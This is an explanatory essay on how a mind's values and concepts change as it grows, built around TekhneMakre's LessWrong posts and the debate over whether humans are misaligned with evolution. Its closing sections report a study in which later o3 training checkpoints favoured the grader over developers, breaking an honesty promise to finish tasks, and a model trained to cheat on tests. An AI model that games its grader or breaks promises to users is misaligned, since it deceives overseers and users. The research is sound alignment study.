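# TekhneMakre on how values and concepts change as minds reflect and grow

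## TekhneMakre's posts and the ideas they rely on

TekhneMakre is the pseudonym of an author on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, philosophy and the dangers of advanced AI. Several of TekhneMakre's posts concern AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to. They also bear on the more general question of what happens to the things a mind cares about when it learns, examines itself and begins to think in new ways.

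At least six posts appear under the name TekhneMakre. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* is a written dialogue with a user called Jacob, dated 19 October 2023, about whether humans ended up pursuing something other than the reproductive success that natural selection favoured in their ancestors. It grew out of an argument in the comments on Jacob's post *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. The *EconTalk podcast* post links to an interview by the programme's host, Russ Roberts, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who holds that AI smarter than people will kill everyone on earth. TekhneMakre added no commentary to the programme's description.

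Two posts argue that part of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, resembles a mostly aligned AI tool serving the rest of the brain. Readers disliked the first version, so TekhneMakre rewrote it and left a note on the original, admitting to not understanding why and pointing people to the rewrite. Another post is about imitation learning, in which developers train an AI to imitate a person. TekhneMakre introduced it as off-the-cuff and maybe nothing new. The remaining post begins with two people, Amanda and Fred, each unique, and describes what makes Amanda particular: her origins, appearance, habits, knowledge and plans.

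This account of the six posts draws on the full text of the dialogue and the link post, but only on the opening lines of the other four. Those lines show what each post is about but are poor evidence of what the author concluded.

The question that joins this material is what makes a mind's later values match its earlier ones if it becomes much more capable by changing how it thinks. The dialogue opens with a related warning from Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, that when an AI's capabilities leap forward, the good behaviour people had seen in it will turn out to be shallow. TekhneMakre similarly predicts that an AI trained to imitate humans would, once it became exceptionally capable, end up working powerfully towards something other than imitation. Jacob thinks the human record gives grounds for more optimism. Their disagreement is hard to judge because "value" and "change" each cover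 several different things.

### Values and the concepts that carry them

A value is something in a mind that steers which outcomes the mind works towards. For example, a parent's wish that a child do well keeps producing new plans as circumstances change, leading to a second job one year and a quarrel with a school the next. LessWrong's topic page *Human Values* defines human values more loosely, as roughly whatever matters to people and what they would hope a well-aligned superintelligence would protect, and suggests that these values are very complex.

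In the dialogue, TekhneMakre tries to rule out confusions that the looser definition allows. Goals about the long-run future, such as a flourishing civilisation of people who make art and understand one another, differ from abilities that help with almost any goal, such as gathering energy. They also differ from the criterion developers use to pick one AI design over another, and from the effects people have already had on the world. These distinctions matter in the parent's case because money helps with nearly everything, so the second job alone is weak evidence of what the parent wants.

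A concept is a mental category or model that a mind uses to sort, predict and reason about things. For example, a gardener with the concept "weed" can sort seedlings at a glance and predict which will choke the beans, even though the category doesn't match any botanist's list of species. An ontology is the whole stock of concepts in which a mind describes the world. (Philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists.) A small child's ontology of money contains coins and notes, while an adult's also includes debts, interest and inflation. The child not only knows fewer facts than the adult but also can't form beliefs about inflation, even false ones.

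Values depend on concepts. "That my child do well" means something only to a mind with some idea of what a child is and what doing well involves. A mind therefore faces an ontological crisis when new understanding replaces the concepts in which its values are stated, and it has to work out what, if anything, those values now require.

### Looking at one's own values

A mind reflects when it examines, and possibly revises, its own beliefs, values and ways of thinking. For example, a man is reflecting when he notices that he always answers his sister's letters last and wonders whether he cares about her less than he thought. He may decide that he does care and start writing sooner, or he may find that he stopped caring years ago and kept saying he cared out of habit.

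A value has reflective stability if a mind keeps it after examining it and gaining the power to change it. A mother's love for her children has this property. She will refuse a pill that would make her stop caring about them, because she judges the offer by the values she has now, and by those values the result is terrible. A smoker, however, may well take a pill that removes his craving for cigarettes. The craving steers his behaviour, as the mother's love steers hers, but it lacks reflective stability.

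Value drift is a change in a mind's values that its earlier self did not intend or would not endorse. For example, someone takes a well-paid job so they can give most of the salary to charity, and fifteen years later they give nothing and feel fine about it. If the same person had set out to become more patient and succeeded, that change in values would not be drift.

One difficulty with the phrase "would not endorse" is that the earlier self might object only because it knew less. A young man brought up to despise some group of people might be horrified to learn that he will marry into it, but few of us would give his horror much weight. We could instead ask what the earlier self would say if it knew everything the later self knows. But learning all of that may turn the earlier self into the later one, in which case any change would pass the test. I know of no reading of the phrase that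 avoids both problems, so anyone planning to protect an AI's values from drift has to decide how much weight to give the objections of an earlier self that knew less.

### Three changes that look alike

Suppose a woman gave up meat because she did not want animals killed for her dinner. One evening, a friend sees her eating from a dish labelled "oysters" but cannot tell why.

She may have learned a new fact. The cook told her that the dish is made of mushrooms, and she still wants what she wanted yesterday. Or she may have replaced a concept. She used to divide living things into animals and plants, and now she divides them by whether they can feel anything, counting oysters among those that can't because they have no brain. Or she may have changed what she values, and no longer minds if animals die for her dinner.

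A standard formula from decision theory keeps these apart. It scores an action a by its expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s), summed over every state s in S

Here S is the set of world states the mind can describe, P(s | a) is the probability it gives to state s if it takes action a, and U(s) is how good it counts that state. Learning a fact changes P, and changing a value changes U. Replacing a concept changes S, and U is undefined for the new states until something supplies their values.

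The woman's old ontology, S, had two states: "an animal dies", with utility −1, and "no animal dies", with utility 0. Her new ontology, S′, has three: "a feeling animal dies", "an unfeeling animal dies" and "no animal dies". To keep using her old utility function U, she needs a translation f that maps each new state to an old one, which gives her a new utility U′(s′) = U(f(s′)). The death of a feeling animal clearly maps to "an animal dies". The death of an unfeeling animal could map to the same state and score −1, or to "no animal dies" and score 0. Both translations give the same score for every cow and chicken she ever refused, but different scores for oysters. U doesn't determine which translation to use, because the states in S don't distinguish feeling animals from unfeeling ones.

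The woman's response to new information distinguishes the cases better than watching her eat. If the cook admitted to lying about the mushrooms, the woman who had learned a fact would stop eating. Good evidence that oysters feel pain would stop the woman who had replaced a concept. Neither would stop the woman who no longer cared.

The line between replacing a concept and changing a value is less sharp than the formula suggests. Perhaps she likes oysters, and that helped her choose the translation that permits them. Most people have seen someone do this and call it rationalisation. Using the formula also doesn't require believing that the human brain contains a simple function U. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, Jacob describes the brain's target as a proxy that varies from person to person and is far more complex than any simple function. The formula is still a way to keep track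 of whether the concept or the value has changed.

### When the thing one cares about does not exist

Concepts can fail more completely than "animal" did. On 18 December 2012 Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime LessWrong contributor, published "Ontological Crisis in Humans" there. The forum's *Human Values* page lists the essay among its readings. Peter de Blanc had used the term "ontological crisis" for artificial agents the year before, and Wei Dai's title applies it to people.

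A human example, not taken from the essay, is a woman who sets out food every evening for her dead grandparents because she wants them not to go hungry. She then comes to believe that the dead do not exist in any form. She still loves her grandparents, and would have refused any pill that made her stop. Her value was stable under reflection, but it has lost its object, because in the world as she now sees it her grandparents can be neither fed nor hungry.

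She could decide that the value rested on a mistake and drop it. She could decide that honouring their memory was what mattered all along, and keep the ritual as it is. Or she could ask what they wanted while they were alive, and take the food to a cousin they used to worry about. While she believed in the spirits, she didn't need to choose among these, so we can't learn much about which one she was pursuing from her past behaviour, or from asking her earlier self, who had no reason to consider the question.

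How serious this is depends on whether the vanished thing was a means or an end. A seventeenth-century physician tried to balance his patients' humours, the four bodily fluids then thought to determine health, because he wanted the patients well. If he stops believing in humours, he still wants that and only needs new treatments. One could likewise say that the grandmother's plate of food was always a means of expressing love, and that losing belief in the spirits merely uncovers this deeper value. That may be right for some people. For others there may be no fact about what they "really" wanted, and they settle it by deciding. People who lose a religious belief seem mostly to go on caring about their friends and families, which suggests that human values depend on many overlapping concepts and can survive the loss of one. An artificial mind may or may not have the same redundancy.

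### Specifications written in today's concepts

People use present-day concepts to tell an AI system what to pursue, whether in written rules or through training examples, but the system may come to think in different concepts. For example, a hospital might want a system to keep its patients alive. For most of history, a person's heartbeat, breathing and brain function stopped within minutes of one another, and "alive" covered all of them. Once mechanical ventilators could keep breathing and heartbeat going after brain function had stopped, doctors and lawmakers had to decide which of the three "alive" had referred to.

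A system that outgrows its designers' ontology could repeat this on a larger scale. The designers supply cases in which they can say who is alive, and the system learns to agree with them on those cases. After more learning, or changes to its own design, it finds a description of bodies and brains that predicts better than the old one, and starts to plan in those terms. Several translations of "alive" into the new description fit all the designers' cases, and the system's behaviour comes to depend on one of them.

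The choice of translation starts to matter as the system becomes more capable. A weak system rarely encounters situations where the translations disagree, but a strong one can create situations that no designer thought to label, such as a body kept going indefinitely without a working brain. It may create a great many of them if its translation counts them as successes. This can happen even if the system isn't hostile and its predictions are correct. Tests that use only familiar cases would not reveal the problem beforehand.

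A system clever enough to find the new description would probably also know what its designers meant, wherever they meant something definite. But knowing what people want doesn't make a system work towards it, and the designers, like the woman with the plate of food, may never have settled the question themselves. A more precise specification helps only so far, because the added detail is also written in the old concepts. The system needs a way to carry a value over from one ontology to another. De Blanc proposed a method for doing this. TsviBT (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen), another LessWrong author, has written essays on novelty, or understanding that is new to a mind and does not readily translate into what it already has.

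## How new concepts change what a value refers to

TekhneMakre's post about Amanda and Fred begins by putting each of them in a class of their own. This opening contains no conclusion about values, so the use of it that follows is this report's, not TekhneMakre's.

Some concepts refer to a single individual. When a neighbour first notices Amanda, his concept of her may amount to "the woman at number twelve with the red coat". Over the next year he learns that she grew up by the sea, speaks Polish, can't drive and means to open a bakery, and that the coat was her sister's. His concept of her has gained a lot of content and lost the part he started with, but it has always referred to the same woman.

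Nothing on the neighbour's list defines Amanda. She would still be Amanda if she forgot her Polish and gave up on the bakery, and a stranger who matched the whole list would not be her. So if the neighbour comes to love her, his value has a fairly secure referent, because he can be wrong about nearly everything on the list and still care about the right person.

You can keep track of a particular person, such as Amanda, by following one life from day to day. Most of what people would ask a machine to pursue is harder to keep track of, because health, freedom and even diamonds are kinds, not individuals. To keep track of a kind, a mind needs a rule for what counts as an instance of it, and that rule is made of concepts the mind may later replace.

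### An agent that wants diamonds

Suppose an agent values diamonds. In its ontology, atoms are the smallest things there are, they last forever, and all carbon atoms are exactly alike. The agent defines a diamond as a stone made of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others in a certain lattice, and gives one point to each such stone. This definition includes every diamond the agent has handled and excludes graphite, which has the same atoms in flat sheets, and quartz, which has different atoms.

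The agent then learns some physics. Atoms consist of a nucleus of protons and neutrons, with electrons around it. All carbon nuclei have six protons, but carbon has several isotopes, which differ in their number of neutrons. About 98.9 per cent of natural carbon is carbon-12, with six neutrons, and nearly all the rest is carbon-13, with seven. Natural carbon also contains traces of carbon-14, which is radioactive. Half of any amount of carbon-14 turns into nitrogen in roughly 5,700 years.

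"Carbon atom" used to mean something that had a certain chemistry, was identical to every other carbon atom, and would last forever. Nothing in the new ontology has all three properties, so the agent has to decide which to keep. If it keeps the chemistry, any nucleus with six protons qualifies. If it keeps the likeness to past samples, only carbon-12 qualifies. If it keeps the permanence, carbon-12 and carbon-13 qualify but carbon-14 doesn't. In this example, a stone counts as a diamond when it has the right lattice and at least 95 per cent of its nuclei qualify.

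| Revised definition | Mined diamond | Graphite | Pure carbon-13 stone | Fresh carbon-14 stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six protons | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carbon-12 only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Six protons and stable | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The definitions agree on the first two columns, which cover the agent's whole past, so an observer who had watched it sort stones for a century could not tell which definition it would adopt. Suppose a factory can make either 100 stones a day from ordinary carbon or 150 from carbon-14. The agent would choose carbon-14 under the first definition, but under the other two it would regard those 150 stones as worthless.

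New concepts can also make a value's units ambiguous. While an agent believes all carbon atoms are alike, it behaves the same whether it wants as many carbon atoms as possible in diamond form or as many grams of diamond as possible. Once it learns that a carbon-13 atom weighs about 8 per cent more than a carbon-12 atom, it has a reason to replace every carbon-12 atom in its vault only if it is counting grams.

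If the designers pointed at sample stones and told the agent to value "whatever these stones are", they would still leave open which properties of the stones matter. Each carbon nucleus in the samples has six protons, but the samples are also almost entirely carbon-12 and almost perfectly stable. Pointing works for Amanda because people already agree, more or less, on what makes someone the same person from one day to the next.

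### De Blanc's translation

Peter de Blanc's 2011 method is an attempt to settle such choices by calculation. It applies to an agent whose old and new models of the world each have a finite number of states. The translation in the oyster example sent each new state to exactly one old state. De Blanc allows it to be uncertain. Write φ(s | s′) for the probability that the new state s′ corresponds to the old state s. The new utility function is then an average of old utilities:

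U′(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) × U(s), summed over every old state s in S

If φ matches a carbon-13 stone to "diamond" with probability 0.9 and to "not diamond" with probability 0.1, and those old states had utilities 1 and 0, the stone gets a utility of 0.9.

The hard part is finding φ. De Blanc's criterion is that the two models should agree about what actions do. Write T_a for the old model's predictions about action a, T′_a for the new model's, and ψ for a second translation that runs from old states to new ones. There are two ways to predict what a will do from a new state. One is to use the new model directly. The other is to translate the state into the old model with φ, predict the result there with T_a, and translate the result back with ψ. In shorthand, reading each chain from right to left, the aim is:

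T′_a ≈ ψ T_a φ and T_a ≈ φ T′_a ψ, for every action a

De Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two probability distributions differ, and looks for the φ and ψ that minimize the total.

This method helps with the diamond case. Much like a mined diamond, a carbon-13 stone cuts glass, burns in oxygen and turns to graphite under strong heat in an airless furnace. Translating it as "not diamond" would make most of those predictions wrong, so the method gives a reason to count the stone as a diamond.

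It is less clear whether a stone made of carbon-14 counts as a diamond. In the old model, a diamond that the agent leaves alone stays a diamond. If "wait" means waiting one day, that is nearly true of a carbon-14 stone too, since each atom has about one chance in three million of decaying. If "wait" means waiting 5,700 years, half the atoms turn into nitrogen and the old model fits the stone very badly. So whether the stone counts may depend on the length of the model's time step, which an engineer probably chose for convenience.

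A deeper limit is that the method preserves what things do, but people often value things for other reasons. Suppose someone made a perfect duplicate of Amanda, who looked the same and responded the same way to every action. De Blanc's criterion would give no reason to match the old "Amanda" to one rather than the other, but the man who loves her would care a great deal which one he had married.

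The averaging formula also keeps U′ between the lowest and highest old utilities. If the new ontology contains something better than anything the agent had imagined, or far worse, U′ can't reflect that. A person who learned that a common industrial process caused terrible suffering of a kind nobody had imagined might reasonably rank it below everything on their old scale.

Searching over every possible translation is also impractical for a realistic model of the world, which has far more states than the handful that such a search can manage. Better algorithms might make the search faster, but they would still optimise the same criterion.

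### When the way of thinking changes too

Learning about isotopes left most of the agent's thinking unchanged. The agent divided an old category more finely and went on sorting, predicting and choosing as before. This is called endosystemic novelty, which fits into a mind the way its existing parts do, like a new word in a language one already speaks. A mind can also acquire what TsviBT (2023), in *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty*, calls diasystemic novelty, which touches many existing parts at once and doesn't fit among them in the old way.

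In one of the essay's examples, a mind develops a habit of rejecting sets of propositions that contradict one another. Its old sentences may remain word for word, but accepting one now rules out others, so acceptance means something different. In another example, an agent keeps its goal but changes its decision theory, the rule it uses to get from beliefs and goals to choices.

Changing an agent's decision theory can reverse its choice even when its values stay the same. Suppose two exact copies of an agent each want diamonds in their own vault. Each can either take one diamond for itself or have three sent to the other, and neither sees the other's choice. Under the expected-utility formula given earlier, which uses the probability of an outcome given the action, sending is better. A copy that sends can expect its twin to send too, so each gets three diamonds. If both take, each gets only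 one. But if the agent switches to a rule that counts only what its own action causes, taking is better, because it adds one diamond whatever the twin does. The agent's utility function and its definition of a diamond haven't changed, so an observer could not predict the reversal from de Blanc's translation, which covers only what the agent values.

New ideas can invalidate a specification that was correct when someone wrote it, because the specification describes one part of the mind and depends on the others without describing them. TsviBT compares it to code whose behaviour changes when someone rewrites a function it calls.

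People mostly get round this with each other by using themselves as the model. To predict what a friend will do about a leaking roof, you think about what you would do, which works because the two of you share so much background. TsviBT calls this gemini modeling, in which an observer understands part of another mind by letting a twin of that part unfold in a similar context. As a mind takes in ideas that no human has, the contexts stop matching, and the observer's twin leads to wrong predictions even about parts of the mind that haven't changed. The observer is then a little like an outsider who hears set theorists discuss "HOD mice" and can tell that they are reasoning, but can't check the steps or see what follows.

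Observers also tend to mistake knowing what a part of a mind is currently for with understanding the part itself. TsviBT gives the example of group theory, the abstract study of symmetry, which grew out of several earlier lines of work. Nobody could easily have inferred the later theory from any one of them. A mind may likewise have several ways of handling the same subject, which the essay calls conceptual Doppelgängers. Someone who finds and understands the one the agent uses to recognise diamonds in its vault, for example, may not know that another guides its mining plans.

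Some things about a growing mind can still be predicted. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, keeps revising his view of a position as he thinks, but a spectator who can't follow any of his thinking can still guess that he will win. A simple, perfect chess program searches a vast number of moves, and we can know that it will win any won position and do nothing else. Similarly, an agent that fundamentally wants only X will use whatever it learns to pursue X.

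That last case would be the most useful one for AI, but it comes close to assuming the answer. X has to be written in some concept, and what happened to the diamond agent's concept could happen to that one too. TsviBT also has a more basic doubt, that a mind's values and its understanding may not be cleanly separable before it has settled on pursuing one fixed kind of world. If so, there is no finished U to translate, and each new idea may change what the mind is after. TsviBT also expects a mind that goes far in this way to become an agent with large effects on the world, partly because finding new ideas takes independent investigation. That would make it hard to let the mind finish learning first and sort out its values afterwards.

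The essay is a chain of arguments with no experiments. It makes a much stronger case that an observer has no guarantee a mind's values will stay the same than that those values will change. A parent can't follow a daughter's doctorate in set theory, but she may love her family just as much at the end of it. We can't tell from alienness alone how often values survive such changes.

### Values that grow simpler

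In all the cases so far, new understanding got in the way of an old value. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, describes a change that doesn't require this, which he calls value systematization. A mind comes to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones.

Suppose the agent values diamonds, sapphires and snowflakes, each under a separate rule. It notices that all three are regular crystals and adopts the single rule that regular crystals are good. Its old concepts still work, so it can tell a sapphire from a snowflake as easily as before. But table salt is also a regular crystal and is much cheaper to make, so the agent soon fills the vault with salt.

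A rough formula, which is an illustration and not Ngo's, brings out the trade involved. The agent picks the set of values V with the lowest cost:

cost(V) = complexity(V) + λ × disagreement(V, old judgements)

The higher λ is, the more weight the agent gives to keeping its old judgements over simplicity. If it had already judged salt worthless, a high enough λ would keep the three rules in place. If it had never considered salt, the broad rule would contradict none of its judgements, so no value of λ would protect the vault. This is the isotope problem again, but with a different starting point. De Blanc starts from a new ontology and tries to lose as little of the old value as possible, while systematization can discard details on purpose.

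Science does something similar with beliefs. Newton's mechanics survives as a special case of relativity, very nearly right at low speeds. But relativity also had to predict things that Newton's theory got wrong, such as the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, and astronomers could check those predictions. It is hard to say what the equivalent check would be for "regular crystals are good". The agent can consult its own reaction to a vault full of salt, if it still has one that is independent of the new rule. People do this too. Someone who has decided that every duty comes down to making people happy may consider telling a dying friend a comforting lie and feel that the theory has left something out. They may then revise the theory or decide that the feeling was a prejudice.

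### Do good concepts converge?

An optimist can answer much of this by saying that good concepts are not arbitrary. In one version of this idea, the alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, very different minds that study the same world tend to arrive at many of the same concepts. For example, a gas in a cylinder has an astronomical number of molecules, and collisions scramble their individual paths almost at once, so the gas affects the rest of the world mainly through its temperature, pressure and volume. Any mind that wants to predict how the piston moves will find those quantities useful. If "diamond" is like "temperature", then a mind that learns more should keep the concept and understand it better.

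The history of chemistry partly supports this. After chemists discovered isotopes early in the twentieth century, they still classed all the isotopes of carbon as carbon, because the number of protons fixes how many electrons a neutral atom has, and the electrons determine nearly all of its chemical behavior. Group theory also supports the optimist. TsviBT uses it to show that the early ideas contained more than anyone could see, but mathematicians working on different problems arrived at the same structure, and the original permutations still counted as examples of it.

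In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that the stones people called jade were two different minerals, now known as jadeite and nephrite. Chemists came to accept the distinction, but this did not settle which mineral a lover of jade had loved, and traders kept selling both.

The diamond agent is in much the same position. Every competent physicist, human or artificial, will have the concepts of a nucleus with six protons, of carbon-12 and of a stable isotope, so convergence gives them a shared list of candidates that includes all three revised definitions. The reply is strongest when one candidate is far more useful for prediction than the rest and people cared about the thing for reasons connected with that usefulness. It is weaker when they cared about something that predicts very little. An original painting and a perfect copy will fade at the same rate and get the same reaction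 from a visitor who doesn't know which is which, yet many people would pay a fortune for the original and nothing for the copy.

A shared list is still useful because a system could, in principle, notice that its candidates disagree about carbon-14 and ask its designers before the factory starts up. The designers could learn enough from a textbook in an afternoon to give a sensible answer. If the candidates differed only in terms that no human had yet learned, the designers probably wouldn't understand the question well enough to answer it.

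## What evolution and the brain suggest about values that outgrow their origin

Arguments about concepts show that a growing mind's values could change, but not how often they do. To learn that, we need cases of minds that became far more capable than the process that gave them their values. Humans are the obvious case. Natural selection shaped people's drives over millions of years in which nobody had reliable contraception or an understanding of heredity. People now have both, so we can see how they use them.

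People in this debate measure the result by inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting the copies that relatives carry. A child has half of its mother's genes and a niece has a quarter of her aunt's. So a woman with two children (2 × 1/2 = 1) does as well as a childless woman whose help lets her sister raise four extra children (4 × 1/4 = 1).

### The argument in five steps

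In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre starts from an argument that was already in circulation. With its assumptions written out, it has five steps:

1. Over many generations, human evolution kept the genetic changes that raised an organism's IGF.
2. This process eventually produced people, who can plan, do science and achieve difficult goals.
3. People don't try to maximise their IGF, although they now understand it and could raise it.
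4. So in the one known case of a process creating general intelligence, the intelligence is misaligned with the process.
5. An AI that developers train by rewarding good behaviour may likewise end up pursuing something else once it is capable enough.

TekhneMakre accepts the first two steps, but is careful about what "human evolution" means. Patterns of any kind that copy themselves tend to become common, a broad process TekhneMakre calls General Evolution. This process contributed little to the design of people. Most of that design arose within the line of our own ancestors, where genes spread by outcompeting rival genes in the same population.

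TekhneMakre also accepts the third step. Many couples who could raise children use contraception, and few men take much interest in donating sperm. TekhneMakre would be revolted by a humanity made up of copies of TekhneMakre. Jacob answers that some people pursue IGF hard, including men who donate sperm compulsively and even commit crimes to father more children. TekhneMakre agrees that these men mostly count as examples, but thinks there are very few of them.

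The fourth step changed during the conversation. TekhneMakre had argued that people are misaligned with evolution, but came to think that this doesn't make much sense, because evolution has no utility function that rates long-run futures and guides a planning agent. A program that searches for fast chip layouts also optimises something, but it takes no account of the rest of the world. TekhneMakre therefore proposes "selection-misalignment" for cases in which a powerful process selects for X and produces a planning agent that pursues Y, and "values-misalignment" for cases in which one agent makes another that pursues its own goal at the expense of its maker's goals.

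People are selection-misaligned with the evolution of their lineage, and TekhneMakre thinks the warning about AI still holds after this correction. Developers also keep the designs that score well on some criterion, and the finished AI need not pursue that criterion. But the correction does limit what we can learn from the human case, because an AI's developers have something to lose, whereas evolution had no goals for contraception to frustrate.

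### Judging by results

Jacob prefers to judge by results. He says that if a typical great ape species scores 1 for copies of its genes, humans score more than 10,000. Human brains have directed most of the world's large changes over the past 10,000 years, so if they had been steering far away from fitness, the human score should be low.

A toy calculation shows why this did not persuade TekhneMakre. Suppose a population's fitness equals its resources multiplied by the share it spends on raising children. It starts with 10 units of resources and spends half of them on children, for a fitness of 5. Technology then raises its resources to 1,000 units, of which it spends 5 per cent on children, for a fitness of 50. Jacob can point to the tenfold rise, but TekhneMakre can reply that a population of IGF maximisers would have reached close to 1,000, and that the rise is weak evidence about people's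 goals because people seek resources whatever they want. If the share later drops to zero, fitness will too, however rich the population is.

Jacob says it is circular to count on such a drop before it has happened. TekhneMakre replies that what people say and feel about their intentions is already historical evidence of them. That seems right, but it is weaker evidence than a birth rate because people often fail to do what they say they will.

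Jacob also thinks the species matters more than the individual, and he applies this to AI in the comments on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*. If power is spread over many AIs, each slightly aligned with humanity, their other goals should cancel out. If each AI's goals are a × H + e, where H is human welfare and e is everything else, then averaging over N AIs shrinks the e part in proportion to 1/√N, provided the e terms are independent and centred on zero. But AIs from the same training process may well share an error, which averaging can't remove. Jacob accepts that things look worse if a single AI takes over. He compares this to one medieval person remaking the world by magic, and gives a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the result would still score reasonably well on IGF.

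### Three claims about fitness

Nate Soares had defended the claim about people a year before the dialogue, in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (So8res, 2022). He complained that discussions of it conflated several claims.

Soares claims that people do not literally optimise for inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) and regularly give some of it up for other things. He imagines an offer to replace a person's enjoyment of scenery and art with a module that serves their fitness more efficiently, and to make them attractive enough to offset anything a potential mate would miss. An IGF maximiser would accept, but Soares would refuse. He also asks whether parents would think almost everything of value had been lost if their children moved to silicon and no longer had genomes.

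Soares makes the more controversial claim that if an AI's goals included goodness only in the way that ours include IGF, the future would not be particularly good. Two goals can favor the same actions in ordinary circumstances but very different ones when a powerful agent pursues one of them to an extreme. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, objected that this reasoning implausibly implies that a copy of him that also valued coffee, at $40 a month, would become seriously misaligned with him as soon as it grew powerful. His example suggests that Soares must also assume that the extra goal keeps absorbing resources. Otherwise, a very rich copy could buy its coffee and spend everything else as Turner would, and the extra goal would do no serious harm.

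Soares's remaining claim is that AIs will not by default leave humanity a significant share of the universe in a spirit of cooperation. He leaves the argument for another time, and facts about human fertility don't settle it.

### Bad at fitness, or after something else?

Shoshannah Tekofsky, another LessWrong user, rejected even the claim about people. She knows some who make all their major decisions with the number and quality of their offspring in mind. She calls humans "mediocre IGF maximizers" (IGF is inclusive genetic fitness) whose environment has changed too fast. The sex drive, she says, led very reliably to children until birth control. She expects that in a few more generations, most people will be descended from those who wanted children regardless of their sex drive.

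Low birth rates don't settle the dispute, because both sides predict them. How people correct course is more informative. Someone who pursues a goal badly will change her behaviour when she learns of a better route, so if people were pursuing IGF, explaining sperm banks to men should be enough to make many of them donate. Tekofsky forecasts a different kind of correction, in which the descendants of people who wanted many children replace people who want few, so later generations have a different goal. A user called tailcalled accepted her forecast and concluded from it that most people alive today are not IGF maximisers.

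TekhneMakre pointed out in the same discussion that sperm banks pay donors, whereas maximisers would pay the banks. Martin Randall found that the banks accept only 1 to 10 per cent of applicants. They also require regular donations and periods of abstinence, which make it harder to find a partner. TekhneMakre called these good points but still thought the case was clear. A cleaner test would be to take men who had already passed the screening, drop the other requirements and the payment, and count how many came back.

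Rob Bensinger suggested looking for cases where making children poorer or less happy would lead to more descendants. Parents who wanted IGF would be strongly tempted to do it, while parents who wanted their children to thrive would be appalled. Randall noted that asking people what they want is less useful, because a secret IGF maximiser would also give the socially acceptable answer.

Some of the dispute turned out to be about the word "optimiser". Tekofsky had been counting people as optimisers even when fear stopped them from taking the action they knew was best. She later marked her essay on the subject as deprecated and thanked the commenters for explaining the different definitions. The remaining factual question, from a comment titled *Evolution has succeeded at aligning homo sapiens brains to date*, is how likely it is that human drives promote IGF only while the environment is similar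 enough to the one in which they evolved.

### Does training work like evolution?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, agrees that people don't pursue IGF but thinks the reasons are specific to evolution. Evolution could alter only the genome, which sets up the brain's learning process and reward circuits. Each person's values then formed within a lifetime, and evolution couldn't change them directly. Our ancestors also had no concept of IGF, so selection couldn't favour reward circuits that would make them value it.

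Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the network to improve its score. Pope argues that gradient descent acts directly on the network's values and thinking, and that an AI will presumably have a concept of human values during training. He makes a similar argument about capabilities in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, where he attributes the sudden growth in human power to causes specific to evolution.

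James Payor replied that gradient descent is just as blind as evolution, because it keeps whatever small changes improve the score and has no separate values module to work on. He also thought that our ancestors did have ideas close to IGF, such as the power of one's family.

Pope has identified a real difference. A mind can't value something it has no concept of, and an AI that has learned from human writing has a concept of what people want. But it also has concepts of other things that go along with high scores, such as the grader, the process that scores its work.

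### A test on an AI in training

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research examined which of these a model follows. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from several stages of one reinforcement learning run, in which a grader scored the model's outputs and training made high-scoring behaviour more likely. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

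As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the grader and a model that follows the developers behave identically. To separate them, the researchers changed what the model believed. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, set in a world where the grader rewards one behaviour and the developers prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of o3 on these documents and a second copy on a set with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each showed the behaviour, f:

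gap = R(grader rewards f, developers oppose it) − R(grader opposes f, developers prefer it)

R is the rate of f, and a positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Each set of documents has to cover both parties. A simpler design, which described only what EU law required, failed because a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership inferred that the leadership would want the same thing. The researchers tested the improved method on three models, each trained to please either the grader, users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time.

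The most striking results come from a task the model can finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. The percentages measure how often it broke that promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking its promise most of the time before it saw any of the documents, about as often as when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. It mostly kept its promise once it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

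Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in 14 sets of coding tasks, using trivial style choices such as single or double quotation marks. The grader's influence relative to users and developers tended to grow over training, while the outcomes of conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

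This result supports the warning that training can produce an AI that pursues something other than what its developers intended, and that ordinary good behaviour can hide the difference. But it fits the evolution argument only loosely, because people came to pursue things other than what selection favoured, whereas the late version of o3 tracked something very close to what training rewarded. A comparable human would organise their life around IGF. In TekhneMakre's terms, the result looks more like values-misalignment than selection-misalignment.

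That could change if the model seeks the grader's approval only as a means to another goal, because it would then have no reason to please a grader that had lost its power over it. The method can't distinguish this possibility from seeking approval for its own sake. The researchers compared stages of training, so the results also don't show what a model would do with its values after reflecting on them.

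### The neocortex as a tool of the older brain

TekhneMakre's two neocortex posts look for an analogy to AI alignment in the brain, where an older system has to direct a cleverer one. In the first, *The male AI alignment solution*, the older system is the brain of an ancestor species, and part of the neocortex now serves it much as an aligned AI tool would. The post distinguishes this from the claim that brains are partly aligned with evolution. Contraception illustrates the difference because it works against inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), but couples who use it still get the sex, comfort and affection that an ancestor's drives would have steered them towards, and they get them partly by planning.

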